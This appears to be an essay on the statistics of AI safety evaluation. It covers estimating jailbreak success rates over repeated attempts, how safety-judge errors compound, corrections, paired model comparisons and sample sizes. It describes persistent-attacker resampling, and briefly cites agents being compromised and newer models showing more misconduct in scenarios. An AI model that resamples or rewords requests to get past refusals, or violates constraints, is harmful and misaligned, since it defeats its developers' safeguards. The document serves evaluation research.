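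Most of these rates were the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model without sampling. In a smaller check, they sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, and the forecasts of the highest rate were off by 17 percentage points on average. The line depends on ten queries, so the result is sensitive to which queries are in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that real users' queries resemble the test queries, and didn't study what happens when the two differ.

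Pass@k at large k depends on the low end of the distribution, where prompts resist almost every attempt, while the worst query depends on the high end. The chance that at least one of N different random prompts gives an unsafe response when each is sent once depends only on the mean rate. For A, with ten prompts, it is $1-0.92^{10}$, or 57%. That figure badly overstated A's pass@10, but it is correct for a user who tries ten different requests instead of repeating one. Jones and colleagues' success with new queries is not evidence that anyone can forecast repeated attempts on the same prompts, and neither is the simplicity of this last formula.

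### How far a forecast can be trusted

The successful forecasts are consistent with the theorem. They show that, on the prompts and models studied so far, the rates near zero have usually been close enough to a Beta distribution to keep errors to a few points. An evaluator with 100 responses per prompt, using attacks and requests like those in Feng and colleagues' test, has some reason to expect similar accuracy at 1,000 attempts, though the forecast is more likely to be too low than too high. The evidence for forecasting 1,000 attempts from ten responses is much weaker, and A's table shows how large the error could be.

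Evaluators can partly check the assumption with their own data. With 100 responses per prompt, they can fit the model to a random ten, forecast pass@100 and compare the forecast with the direct estimate. If the forecast is far off, they have good reason not to publish one for 1,000 attempts. A close forecast is encouraging, but the check tests rates around 1% and provides little evidence about rates around 0.1%. Singh and Singh ask evaluators to publish such a check with any forecast, and to separate three kinds of result: direct estimates up to n, the range compatible with the data beyond n, and forecasts that depend on a model.

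How much support a forecast needs also depends on its purpose. Pass@k can't fall as k rises, so the measured pass@n is a floor for every larger number of attempts, apart from sampling error. If that floor is already too high for release, the developer doesn't need a forecast. But a claim that few prompts will fail within 1,000 attempts depends almost entirely on failure rates too small for a short test to detect. A developer making that claim should send each prompt in at least a random subset 1,000 times.

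## Whether judging errors grow with the number of attempts

Sending a prompt 1,000 times also gives the judge 1,000 chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of safe responses, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a completely safe prompt at least once in n responses is

$$1-(1-f)^n .$$

If the judge wrongly flags each refusal with probability f = 1%, and its errors are independent, a prompt that the model always refuses has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag after ten responses and a 63% chance after 100. The any-success rate counts every prompt flagged this way as a failure.

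Sampling more responses doesn't increase the bias that judging errors add to the mean rate of unsafe responses. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is vθ + f(1 − θ) regardless of the number of responses, where θ is the true share of unsafe responses, v is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of safe responses that it flags. A false-alarm rate of 1% can raise the expected rate by at most one percentage point.

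Suppose model A's labels are all correct, and a second judge with a 1% false-alarm rate and no misses labels the same 1,000 responses. It will wrongly flag about nine of the 920 safe responses. About eight of those will come from the 80 prompts with no unsafe responses, and they will turn seven or eight of these prompts into failures. The mean rate rises from 8.0% to 8.9%, and the any-success rate rises from 20% to about 28%. If there were 100 responses per prompt and the same 80 prompts still produced no unsafe responses, the mean rate would stay at 8.9%, but the any-success rate would be about 71%.

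Missed unsafe responses affect the any-success rate less as attempts increase. A judge that misses 10% of them lowers A's mean rate from 8.0% to 7.2%, but lowers the any-success rate only from 20% to about 19%, because a prompt with five unsafe responses almost always gets at least one flag. For rare failures, missing 10% of unsafe responses has about the same effect as making 10% fewer attempts. Misses do compound in pass^k, because a single miss stops a prompt from counting. The same judge would reduce A's pass^10 from 4% to 1.4%.

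### One hundred answers to each request

Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer each of 50 unchanged requests 100 times at temperature 0.8, and counted a request as successful if at least one answer was successful. Their results show how widely judges can diverge after many attempts. The single-response figures come from the paper's main benchmark, which used the same requests and settings.

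| Method of judging | What counts as success | 1 response | 100 responses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Keyword matching | No stock refusal phrase | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Risk score above 0.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with the StrongREJECT criteria | Specific and convincing answer | 0% | 50% |
| Informal manual review | A reviewer's own judgement | not done | about 42% |

With one response per request, the three automated methods agreed exactly, but that did little to rule out large judging errors with more responses. A rule that flagged 4% of responses at random would have a 13% chance of flagging none of the 50 requests when each had one response. With 100 responses per request, it would have a 43% chance of flagging all 50 at least once.

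The experiment shows that a response can avoid refusing without giving help, since some of the answers without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request. Judging errors are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the manual reviewer still counted about 21 of the 50 requests as successes.

Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for individual responses, and the methods define success differently, so their results don't give an error rate for any judge or show which one is wrong when two disagree. The manual reviewer had no written criteria, and the gap between 50% and 42% is only four requests. Large gaps can also arise with few responses per request. In the main benchmark, which used four responses per request, requests translated into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to keyword matching and 2.7% according to Qwen3. Of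 the 50 final responses the researchers reviewed from one model, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

### When a judge repeats its mistakes

The 63% figure applies if false alarms are scattered at random across responses. In practice, a judge tends to repeat a mistake on similar responses, and responses to the same prompt are often similar. A judge that mislabels crime fiction as instructions might flag half of the safe responses to one prompt and none of the responses to another. If 2% of prompts have a false-alarm rate of 50% and the rest have none, the overall rate is still 1%, but false alarms can't raise the any-success rate by more than two percentage points, however many attempts there are.

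The beta-binomial model can describe such clustering if each safe prompt has its own false-alarm rate. With an average rate of 1%, the chance that a safe prompt gets at least one flag is:

| Intraclass correlation of false alarms | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.8% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

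False alarms raise the mean rate equally in every row.

Results from Feng and colleagues rule out the top row for at least some judges. After 1,000 attempts per request in one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, two judges put the any-success rate at 75.2% and 72.2%. Independent false alarms at a rate of 1% would have raised both figures to nearly 100%. If the false-alarm rate was the same for all responses, it could have been at most about 0.14%. The two judges differed more on Llama 3.1 8B, at 98.7% and 92.7%.

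There is also direct evidence that judging errors cluster. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited safety judges against human labels and found that their accuracy varied considerably from one harmful request to another. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checked responses against question-specific checklists, and 25 of its 85 errors fell on five of the 130 checklist lines.

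Clustered mistakes inflate the any-success rate less, but they are harder to notice because a prompt with five flags looks like a confirmed failure. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people graded 400 responses that a judge had flagged. When the judge had flagged only one response to a prompt, that flag was correct 54% of the time. If a prompt had five flags of that accuracy, all five would be wrong about 2% of the time with independent errors, but 46% of the time if the judge was repeating one mistake.

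The same paper reports that correcting for false alarms barely changes any-success rates over 50 responses. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, the any-success rate fell from 65% to 62%, while the single-response rate fell from 32% to 25%. The paper's explanation is that most successful prompts had several harmful responses. This is reasonable, but it holds only if the judge didn't repeat the same mistake across a prompt's flagged responses. The single-response corrections also don't match the reported precision of 59%, which would have reduced 32% to 19%.

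In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people judged only 1,437 (22%) of 6,642 flagged responses to be harmful. The responses came from five types of attack on four open-weight models. (The paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless.) A single flag was especially weak evidence of harm in attacks that sample very many responses, so the paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

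That 22% depends on the share of responses that are truly unsafe, as well as on the judge. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate and no misses would be right about 22% of its flags if 0.28% of responses were truly unsafe. The "coin flip" in the title refers to accuracy on a balanced selection of responses that one judge had already flagged, which leaves out ordinary refusals, the easiest responses to label.

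### How much repeated judging can repair

Some evaluators ask the judge about each response several times and take the majority verdict. This removes mistakes that vary from one verdict to the next but leaves the consistent ones, and more repeats only make those wrong verdicts look more certain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority. But the median question had a rate of only 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, and about a third of the questions got the same verdict every time. It took an average of 11 repeats to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50.

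*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* compared repeated ratings with human labels. Seven open-weight models judged whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the paper found that ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Under the fitted statistical model, even an unlimited number of ratings would be worth fewer than two independent ones.

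The study also tested latent class models, which estimate a judge's error rates without human labels by inferring each item's true label from the pattern of ratings. The standard version assumes that ratings of an item are independent once its true label is fixed, so it treats consistent ratings as accurate. In all 42 settings, its 95% intervals for the rate at which judges accept wrong answers missed the rate measured with human labels. Intervals from a beta-binomial version, which allows for correlated ratings, contained that rate in 90% of settings on the balanced set but only 57% on a harder one. Most of the misses on the harder set came from judges that accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones, which can't be detected from ratings alone.

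These figures may not carry over to safety tests, because the task was checking answers and each set of ratings covered a single response. Different responses to one prompt are less alike than ten readings of the same response, so the correlation that determines how errors compound is probably lower than the 0.50 to 0.93 found here.

Using several judge models helps less than using the same number of independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten open-weight judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones on a general test set and 2.9 on a safety set. Three leading models from different companies were worth only 1.4 on both. On the safety set, these three judges were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 68% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that all nine judges on a panel were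 wrong about 5.1% of items, while less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Repeated votes also use the same judge instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording those instructions, without changing the judge model, could shift a safety result by as much as 24 percentage points.

### Correcting the mean rate

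If evaluators know a judge's error rates, they can reverse their effect on the mean rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a 1978 method for medical tests by Rogan and Gladen. If $\bar{s}$ is the measured mean rate, the corrected rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\bar{s}-f}{v-f}.$$

The denominator is usually written as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is 1 − f. To estimate v and f, people label a calibration set of responses that the judge has also labelled. With $L_0$ safe and $L_1$ unsafe responses in that set, the standard error is

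$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\theta)=\frac{1}{v-f}\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}(\bar{s})^2+(1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{L_0}+\hat\theta^2\,\frac{v(1-v)}{L_1}} .$$

Lee and colleagues calculate the first term as if all test responses were independent. Repeated responses need Miller's standard error there instead.

Suppose A's judge wrongly flagged 2 of 200 safe calibration responses and caught 90 of 100 unsafe ones. The corrected mean rate is 7.9%, close to the measured 8.0% because false alarms and misses nearly cancel at this level. The standard error rises from 2.24 to 2.63 points, which gives an interval of 2.7% to 13.0%. For the fixed list of 100 prompts, it rises from 0.52 to 0.97 points, so uncertainty about the judge matters more than uncertainty about the model. Most of the uncertainty about the judge comes from its false-alarm rate, so extra labelling should go mainly to safe responses. For small calibration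 sets, Lee and colleagues also add a few artificial successes and failures to each count, so that a judge with no observed errors doesn't appear perfect.

Evaluators can use a bootstrap instead. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, resamples whole papers, draws new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity, applies the correction, and repeats this 10,000 times. A safety test would resample prompts rather than papers.

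The correction becomes unstable when v and f are close. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured a difference between them of only 0.094 for one judge on a model's biology answers, which would multiply any error in the numerator by more than ten. Small calibration sets can leave the correction imprecise even with better judges. With 48 labelled responses per condition, *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected a difference between two conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to 19.7.

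### Why the any-success rate needs a different correction

Applying the same formula to A's any-success rate of 20% raises it to 21.3%, when it should be lowered to account for false alarms. The values of v and f describe the labelling of one response, but each prompt had ten responses, any of which could be flagged.

Veterinarians face the same difficulty when they test a few animals to decide whether a herd is infected. *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle* explains that the chance of correctly clearing a healthy herd depends only on the number of animals tested and the test's specificity. The chance of detecting an infected herd also depends on how many of its animals are infected. With ten animals tested for brucellosis, the chance of detection was 84% if 15% of the herd was infected and 91% if 20% was. Similarly, a judge's sensitivity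 for prompts varies with the number of unsafe responses, so it is more likely to catch a prompt with five unsafe responses than a prompt with one.

The correction works if evaluators apply it to each response before combining the results. They give each response labelled safe the weight v/(v − f), and each response labelled unsafe the weight −(1 − v)/(v − f). The expected weight is then 1 − p, the true chance of a safe response. If labelling errors are independent, the product of a prompt's n weights is an unbiased estimate of $(1-p)^n$, the chance that all n responses are safe. Subtracting each product from 1 and averaging over prompts gives the corrected any-success rate. Individual prompts can get impossible values, such as −12%, so only the average is meaningful.

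For A, with v fixed at 90%, the results depend heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Corrected mean rate | Corrected any-success rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 8.9% | 21.1% |
| 0.5% | 8.4% | 16.6% |
| 1% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 1.2% |

Two false alarms in 200 safe responses are compatible with any false-alarm rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. That range is narrow enough for correcting the mean rate but almost useless for correcting the any-success rate. If false alarms cluster by prompt, the correction formula also subtracts too much from the any-success rate.

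### Reading the flagged responses

Supporters of the any-success rate can reply that they don't need a formula, because people can read the flagged responses. Model A has 80 flagged responses on 20 prompts, and a reviewer can move to the next prompt after confirming one unsafe response.

Reviewers should start with the prompts that failed only once. If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, about 96% of the safe prompts wrongly flagged in ten responses have exactly one flag. If 54% of single flags were correct, as in the audit of 400 responses, about five of A's ten single-failure prompts would remain and the any-success rate would fall to about 15%. With 100 responses per prompt, only 58% of the wrongly flagged prompts would have exactly one flag, and clustered mistakes would reduce that share further, so reviewers should check every flagged prompt.

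Testing livestock for disease offers a precedent. In *Occurrence and spread of influenza A(H1N1)pdm09 virus infection in Norwegian pig herds*, running a second type of test on every positive sample raised the specificity for whole herds to almost 100%. A simpler rule is to require two flags before counting a prompt as failed. In *Strategies for screening young stock for antibodies*, a higher threshold cleared more healthy cattle herds but missed more infected ones. On A, a two-flag rule would cut the any-success rate from 20% to 10%. It would discard every prompt flagged only once, including the real failures that the any-success rate is meant to catch.

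The reply is convincing for tests of A's size. Reading by hand becomes laborious when an attack makes thousands of attempts per prompt, as the 6,642 labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest. Reviewers also need written criteria, or the result will depend on who reads the responses.

Reviewers who read only flagged responses can't find the unsafe ones the judge missed, so they should also read a random sample of the rest. If they read 300 of A's 920 unflagged responses and found none unsafe, they could be 95% confident that the judge had missed at most seven. If all seven came from different clean prompts, they would add seven points to the any-success rate.

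## How to decide which of two models is safer

Much of the uncertainty in a single model's rate comes from which prompts the evaluators happened to pick. If two models answer the same prompts, a comparison can remove much of this uncertainty. A's 100 prompts may include unusually many that draw unsafe responses, but B answered the same ones. Evaluators should therefore subtract one model's result from the other's on each prompt, and then analyse the differences:

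| Number of prompts | Share unsafe, A | Share unsafe, B | A minus B (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 100% | 50% | +50 |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | +40 |
| 10 | 0% | 10% | −10 |
| 81 | same as B | same as A | 0 |

The differences average 3.0 points over the 100 prompts. Applying Miller's formula to the differences instead of the shares gives a standard error of 1.35 points and a 95% interval from 0.35 to 5.65. A is therefore worse than B on the mean rate, though the interval only just excludes zero.

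A and B have different results on only 19 prompts, so a second test is worthwhile. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes one that randomly flips the sign of each difference, as if swapping the two models' labels on that prompt. Only 3.3% of the possible combinations of flips give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. A did worse on nine prompts and B on ten, so the result in B's favour comes entirely from the size of the differences.

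### Four intervals for one difference

Other methods give the same 3.0 points with different margins:

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unpaired | 2.50 | −1.9 to 7.9 |
| All responses pooled | 1.10 | 0.84 to 5.16 |
| Paired, for new prompts | 1.35 | 0.35 to 5.65 |
| Paired, for these 100 prompts only | 0.81 | 1.4 to 4.6 |

The unpaired method adds the squares of the two models' own standard errors and takes the square root. That would be right if A and B had answered different prompts. Here it counts the luck of the prompt selection twice, although most of it affects both models alike. Miller gives the formula that connects the two methods:

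$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B},$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' shares across prompts. For A and B, ρ is 0.88, which reduces the standard error from 2.50 to 1.35 points. Miller recommends publishing this correlation with every comparison.

Pooling treats the 1,000 responses from each model as independent. Ignoring the similarity of responses to the same prompt makes the interval too narrow, while ignoring that both models received the same prompts makes it too wide. These two errors nearly cancel for A and B, but they may not in other data.

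The last interval is the narrowest because it covers only the randomness of the responses.

### Why the design effect misleads

The design effects calculated earlier, 6.8 for A and 2.65 for B, correct the pooled standard error of each model's own rate. Applying them to the comparison reproduces the unpaired interval, because they count all variation between prompts as noise. For the comparison, only variation in the gap between the two models matters. The correct variance of the difference between A and B is about 1.5 times the pooled variance.

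*Who Gets Named* gave four language models the same 120 prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol named an individual in 21.8% of its responses and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 9.3%. If all 1,200 responses were independent, this gap would be about 6 times its standard error. The study compared the models within each prompt and got a ratio of 6.85. Widening the standard error to account for the study's design effect of 5.90 would have wrongly reduced the ratio to about 2.5.

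The study's main test shuffles the outcomes among the 20 responses to each prompt and measures how often the shuffled data separate the models as clearly as the real data do. A small p-value shows that the models differ on those 120 prompts. To generalize to new prompts, evaluators also have to account for how much the gap between the models varies from prompt to prompt, as it does for A and B. The paired standard error includes this variation.

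### The same data, the opposite answer

The any-success rate gives the opposite ranking. A fails on 20 prompts, and B fails on those same 20 plus ten more.

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for yes-or-no results. It uses only the prompts on which the two models' results differ. If the models were equally likely to fail, each of these prompts would be as likely to be one that only A fails as one that only B fails. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish language model with Llama 3.1 8B, calculates the exact version of the test this way. For A and B, there are ten such prompts, and B fails all of them. If the models were equally likely to fail, the chance of the same model failing all ten would be 2 × 0.5^10, or 0.002. B is therefore worse by this measure. The share of prompts it fails is 10 percentage points higher than A's, with a 95% interval from 4.1 to 15.9.

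An evaluator who treated the 20% and 30% as results from separate prompt sets would get a p-value of about 0.10 and might conclude that the models don't differ. It would also be a mistake to create 1,000 pairs by matching A's first response with B's first, A's second with B's second, and so on, because the matching is arbitrary and pairs from the same prompt aren't independent.

The paired method also works for pass@k if evaluators subtract the two models' estimates on each prompt:

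| Attempts k | Pass@k, A | Pass@k, B | A minus B (points) | 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 8.0% | 5.0% | +3.0 | 0.35 to 5.65 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 8.9% | +1.8 | −1.2 to 4.7 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.1% | +0.4 | −2.9 to 3.7 |
| 4 | 13.9% | 14.9% | −1.0 | −4.6 to 2.5 |
| 5 | 15.0% | 17.5% | −2.5 | −6.3 to 1.3 |
| 10 | 20.0% | 30.0% | −10.0 | −15.9 to −4.1 |

The curves cross between three and four attempts. Model A is clearly worse at one attempt, and model B is clearly worse from seven attempts on. From two to six attempts, the data don't show which is worse.

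Both findings are sound because they measure different risks. A company worried about ordinary users, who ask once, should prefer B, and one worried about persistent attackers should prefer A. More data would make both results more precise but wouldn't necessarily remove the conflict.

The finding against B is more fragile than its p-value suggests, because it comes from ten single responses. If reviewers read them and decided that five were safe, the count would drop to five to zero and the p-value would rise to 0.06.

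### Reversals in published results

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested how building a model into a scientific agent affects its refusals. They sent 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, alone and inside five agent systems, and sampled three responses per request except in one adaptive attack. With GPT-5.6-Luna and requests reworded in the past tense, the agent system STELLA lowered the mean rate of unsafe responses from 26.7% to 22.7% but raised pass@3, the share of requests with at least one unsafe response in three, from 36% to 40%. The model alone gave 40 unsafe responses across 18 requests, while the agent gave 34 across 20.

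In six of the 60 comparisons with three responses per request, the mean rate fell but pass@3 rose. Each rise was only one or two requests out of 50. Even if two requests had become unsafe and none had become safe, McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.5. These cases show that the choice of measure can change the direction of a published result, but they don't establish a real change in either direction.

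The largest effects in the study appear on both measures. The agent system DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2's mean rate on direct requests from 1.3% to 50.0% and its pass@3 from 2% to 72%.

Milletarì and Kundu's Qwen model gives better evidence that a gap can depend on k, because its gains from reinforcement learning faded as the number of attempts rose. At one attempt, the trained model led by an average of 9.0 points across the five business areas. Milletarì and Kundu give standard errors of about one point for the gap in each area, roughly what the randomness of the runs alone would produce, so those errors apply to the tested tasks. For new tasks, even the unpaired method gives an interval of about 4.5 to 13.5 points for the average gap, so the advantage at one attempt is real for both the tested tasks and new ones.

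The measures often agree. *V³AST-Bench* compared two generations of Qwen models on 812 combinations of task and agent software, with four runs of each. The older model was compromised at least once on 310 combinations where the newer one never was, and the reverse happened on five. On the 388 combinations where both were compromised at least once, the average share of compromised runs was 96.1% for the older model and 76.2% for the newer one. McNemar's test would overstate the evidence because combinations that share a task are related, but a count of 310 to 5 leaves little doubt that the newer model is safer on this benchmark.

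### When two rates can be compared at all

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. "Conceptual coherence" means that the two rates estimate quantities it makes sense to compare, and "measurement validity" means that each rate is a good estimate of its quantity. A significance test can't make a comparison between two different quantities valid. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, which would be unfair however large the trial was.

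One recommendation is that evaluators write down what counts as a success, which population of requests the test represents, and what resources the attacker has. When a test samples repeated responses, the reports on both models should therefore estimate the same quantity at the same k, using the same prompts, judge and sampling settings.

In the criticised comparison, the researchers gave one attack 392 tries per prompt and its rival only one. They could have made the test fairer by counting the rival as successful if any of 392 candidate prompts worked, since it had already generated 500 for each request.

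Changing the prompts can reorder models almost as much as shuffling them at random would. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ranked 13 models by attack success rate, once for attacks on the "data surface" and once for attacks on the "schema surface". The two rankings disagreed on 35 of the 78 pairs of models (44.9%, interval 39.7% to 52.6%). Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half.

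The same judge can have different error rates on the two models' responses, which can bias the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that are both unsafe half the time and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's responses. The judge could still report 46% of one model's responses as unsafe and 60% of the other's if it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. For A and B, suppose the judge wrongly flagged 1% of B's safe responses and none of A's. The resulting nine or ten false flags could account for nearly all of B's extra failed prompts. Evaluators should therefore measure the judge's errors separately for each model.

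A low rate can also mean that a model isn't capable of the harmful task. On direct requests, DrugAgent with GPT-6-Luna had a mean rate of 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for GPT-6-Luna alone. Yet DrugAgent explicitly refused only 8.7% of the time, while GPT-6-Luna alone refused 46.0% of the time. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to remain a safeguard as models improve. *V³AST-Bench* reduces this problem by comparing only combinations that meet its capability criteria for both models.

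### Two published reports with different numbers of responses

Readers often have reports from two developers, one that sampled ten responses per prompt and one that sampled fifty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining single-attempt and multi-attempt rates into one curve for a model unless the attacks, judges and sampling rules are the same. If they are, some comparisons are still possible.

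Ideally, both reports give the number of unsafe responses for each prompt. A reader can then calculate pass@k for both models at any k up to ten and, if the prompts are the same and can be matched between reports, analyse the paired differences. If the reports give only how many prompts had each count, the reader can still calculate both pass@k curves but has to use the unpaired interval.

If both reports give a mean rate with a standard error across prompts, the reader can compare the means, because their expected values don't depend on the number of responses per prompt. Miller notes that the unpaired formula works even if the two developers used different random subsets of the same questions. When the prompts are the same, the unpaired interval is usually too wide, so a difference that is significant even by this interval is convincing.

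The comparison is hardest when each report gives only an any-success rate. Suppose A's report gives 20% after ten attempts and a rival's report gives 5% after fifty, on the same 100 prompts. An any-success rate can't fall as attempts are added, so at every k from ten to fifty, A's rate is at least 20% and the rival's is at most 5%. Apart from sampling error, the rival is therefore safer across that range. The unpaired interval for the 15-point gap is about 6 to 24 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

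If the rival's report instead gives 40% after fifty attempts, the two results don't show which model is safer. Each extra attempt adds no more to pass@k than the one before, so the rival's pass@10 is at least a fifth of its pass@50 and could be anywhere from 8% to 40%. A's pass@50 could be anywhere from 20% to 67%. Either model could therefore be safer at ten attempts, at fifty, or at both.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

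Before running a test, evaluators can estimate how likely it is to detect a difference that matters. This probability is called the test's power, and 80% is a common target. To detect a difference of δ in the mean rate with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula requires

$$M=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_{w,A}^2+\sigma_{w,B}^2}{n}\right)$$

prompts, where $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true difference between the models, and the two $\sigma_w^2$ terms are their within-prompt variances. Evaluators can estimate all three from an earlier test with repeated responses. For A and B, $\omega^2$ is about 0.0117 and the within-prompt variances are 0.0267 and 0.0389. Detecting a 3-point difference would require:

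| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Responses per model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 674 | 674 |
| 2 | 389 | 778 |
| 5 | 217 | 1,085 |
| 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Unlimited | 103 | – |

With 100 prompts and ten responses to each, the evaluators had only about a 60% chance of finding a true difference of 3 points. To reach 80%, they would have needed 160 prompts if both models answered the same ones, or 548 per model if each answered different ones.

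Sampling more responses per prompt helps more when comparing two models than when estimating one model's rate. Pairing the models' results by prompt removes much of the variation between prompts, so randomness in the responses makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. In Miller's example with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

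Comparing two models takes far more prompts when failures are rare. Kaur describes a 50% reduction as the improvement safety reports most commonly claim. Suppose the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and each model answers its own set of prompts once. Detecting the change with 80% power takes about 3,700 prompts per model, even with a one-sided test for improvement. If both models answer the same prompts and the new one never fails on a prompt the old one refused, about 1,350 would be enough, which is still more than the 520 in AdvBench.

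The smallest difference that McNemar's test can find significant can be calculated in advance. The exact p-value falls below 0.05 only if the two models' results differ on at least six prompts, and if they differ on exactly six, all six must favor the same model. With 50 requests, as in the chemistry study, a change in pass@3 of less than 12 points therefore cannot be significant.

### Many comparisons and the choice of k

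If evaluators compare two equally safe models in twelve independent harm categories at the 5% level, they have a 46% chance of wrongly finding a difference in at least one. Holm's method controls this risk. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05.

Chandrahas applied this correction to nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a ranking that involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Without it, all three would have been significant under the usual unpaired formula. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, and a paired analysis of individual questions might have found significant differences between more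 of the models.

A category with few prompts may be unable to show a statistically significant difference between the models, however large the difference is. If evaluators divide 96 prompts evenly among twelve categories, each has eight. Even if one model failed on all eight and the other on none, McNemar's p-value would be 0.008, and Holm's method requires 0.004 or less for the first of twelve tests. The evaluators could write more prompts or test only the few categories they care about most.

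A developer looking for regressions may reasonably prefer a weaker correction, because missing a real regression can do more harm than investigating a false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, also in Chandrahas's library, limits the expected share of false findings among those reported instead of the chance of any false finding. Milletarì and Kundu compared their two Qwen models task by task without a correction and found significant changes on 164 of 507 tasks. Chance alone would produce about 25 if the intervals were accurate. Most of the changes are probably real, but the list doesn't show which ones.

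Evaluators should also choose the number of attempts, k, before the test, because whether A or B looks safer depends on k. They should name one main measure, based on who is likely to misuse the model and how often they can try, and can report other values of k as secondary results. If evaluators decide in advance to test both the mean rate and the any-success rate, Holm's method applies to the two p-values. Both findings about A and B remain statistically significant after this correction.

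### Testing for "no worse than"

A developer replacing a model often wants to know only whether the new one is at least as safe as the old one. Newer models aren't always safer. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) ran older and newer models from nine product families through the same 40 scenarios. The newer model had a lower rate of misconduct in five families and a higher rate in the other four.

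A developer can use a non-inferiority test to check that a new model isn't unacceptably less safe than the old one. The developer first sets a margin, the largest acceptable increase in the rate. The new model passes if the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the increase is below that margin. Finding no significant difference between the models isn't enough, because a small enough test will rarely find one even if the new model is less safe.

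Suppose A is the current model, B is its replacement, and the developer has set a non-inferiority margin of 5 points for pass@5. B's pass@5 is 2.5 points higher, and the upper limit on the increase is 5.7 points, so B fails the non-inferiority test. The developer could still truthfully report no significant difference, because the ordinary 95% interval includes zero. On the mean rate, B would pass with any margin, because the upper limit on the increase is below zero.

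Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an original, performs as well as the original. None of the claims included a numerical margin set in advance. Similar average scores can also hide many differences on individual problems. Two compressed versions of one model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems, but exactly one of them was right on 17.7% of the problems.

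That share of disagreements, d, determines how large the test has to be. For a margin m and two models with equal true rates, Singh's formula is

$$M=\left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{m}\right)^2 d .$$

For the two compressed models and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives 2,730 problems. That is enough for 80% power in a non-inferiority test, but it gives only about 60% power to show equivalence, meaning that neither model is worse than the other by more than the margin. Singh presents 2,730 problems as enough for 80% power to show equivalence, but that would require about 3,780.

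Models A and B disagree on 10% of prompts when measured by any-success rate. At that rate of disagreement, a non-inferiority test would need 248 prompts for a 5-point margin and 1,546 for a 2-point margin. If the new model were truly one point worse, the 2-point margin would require about four times as many prompts.

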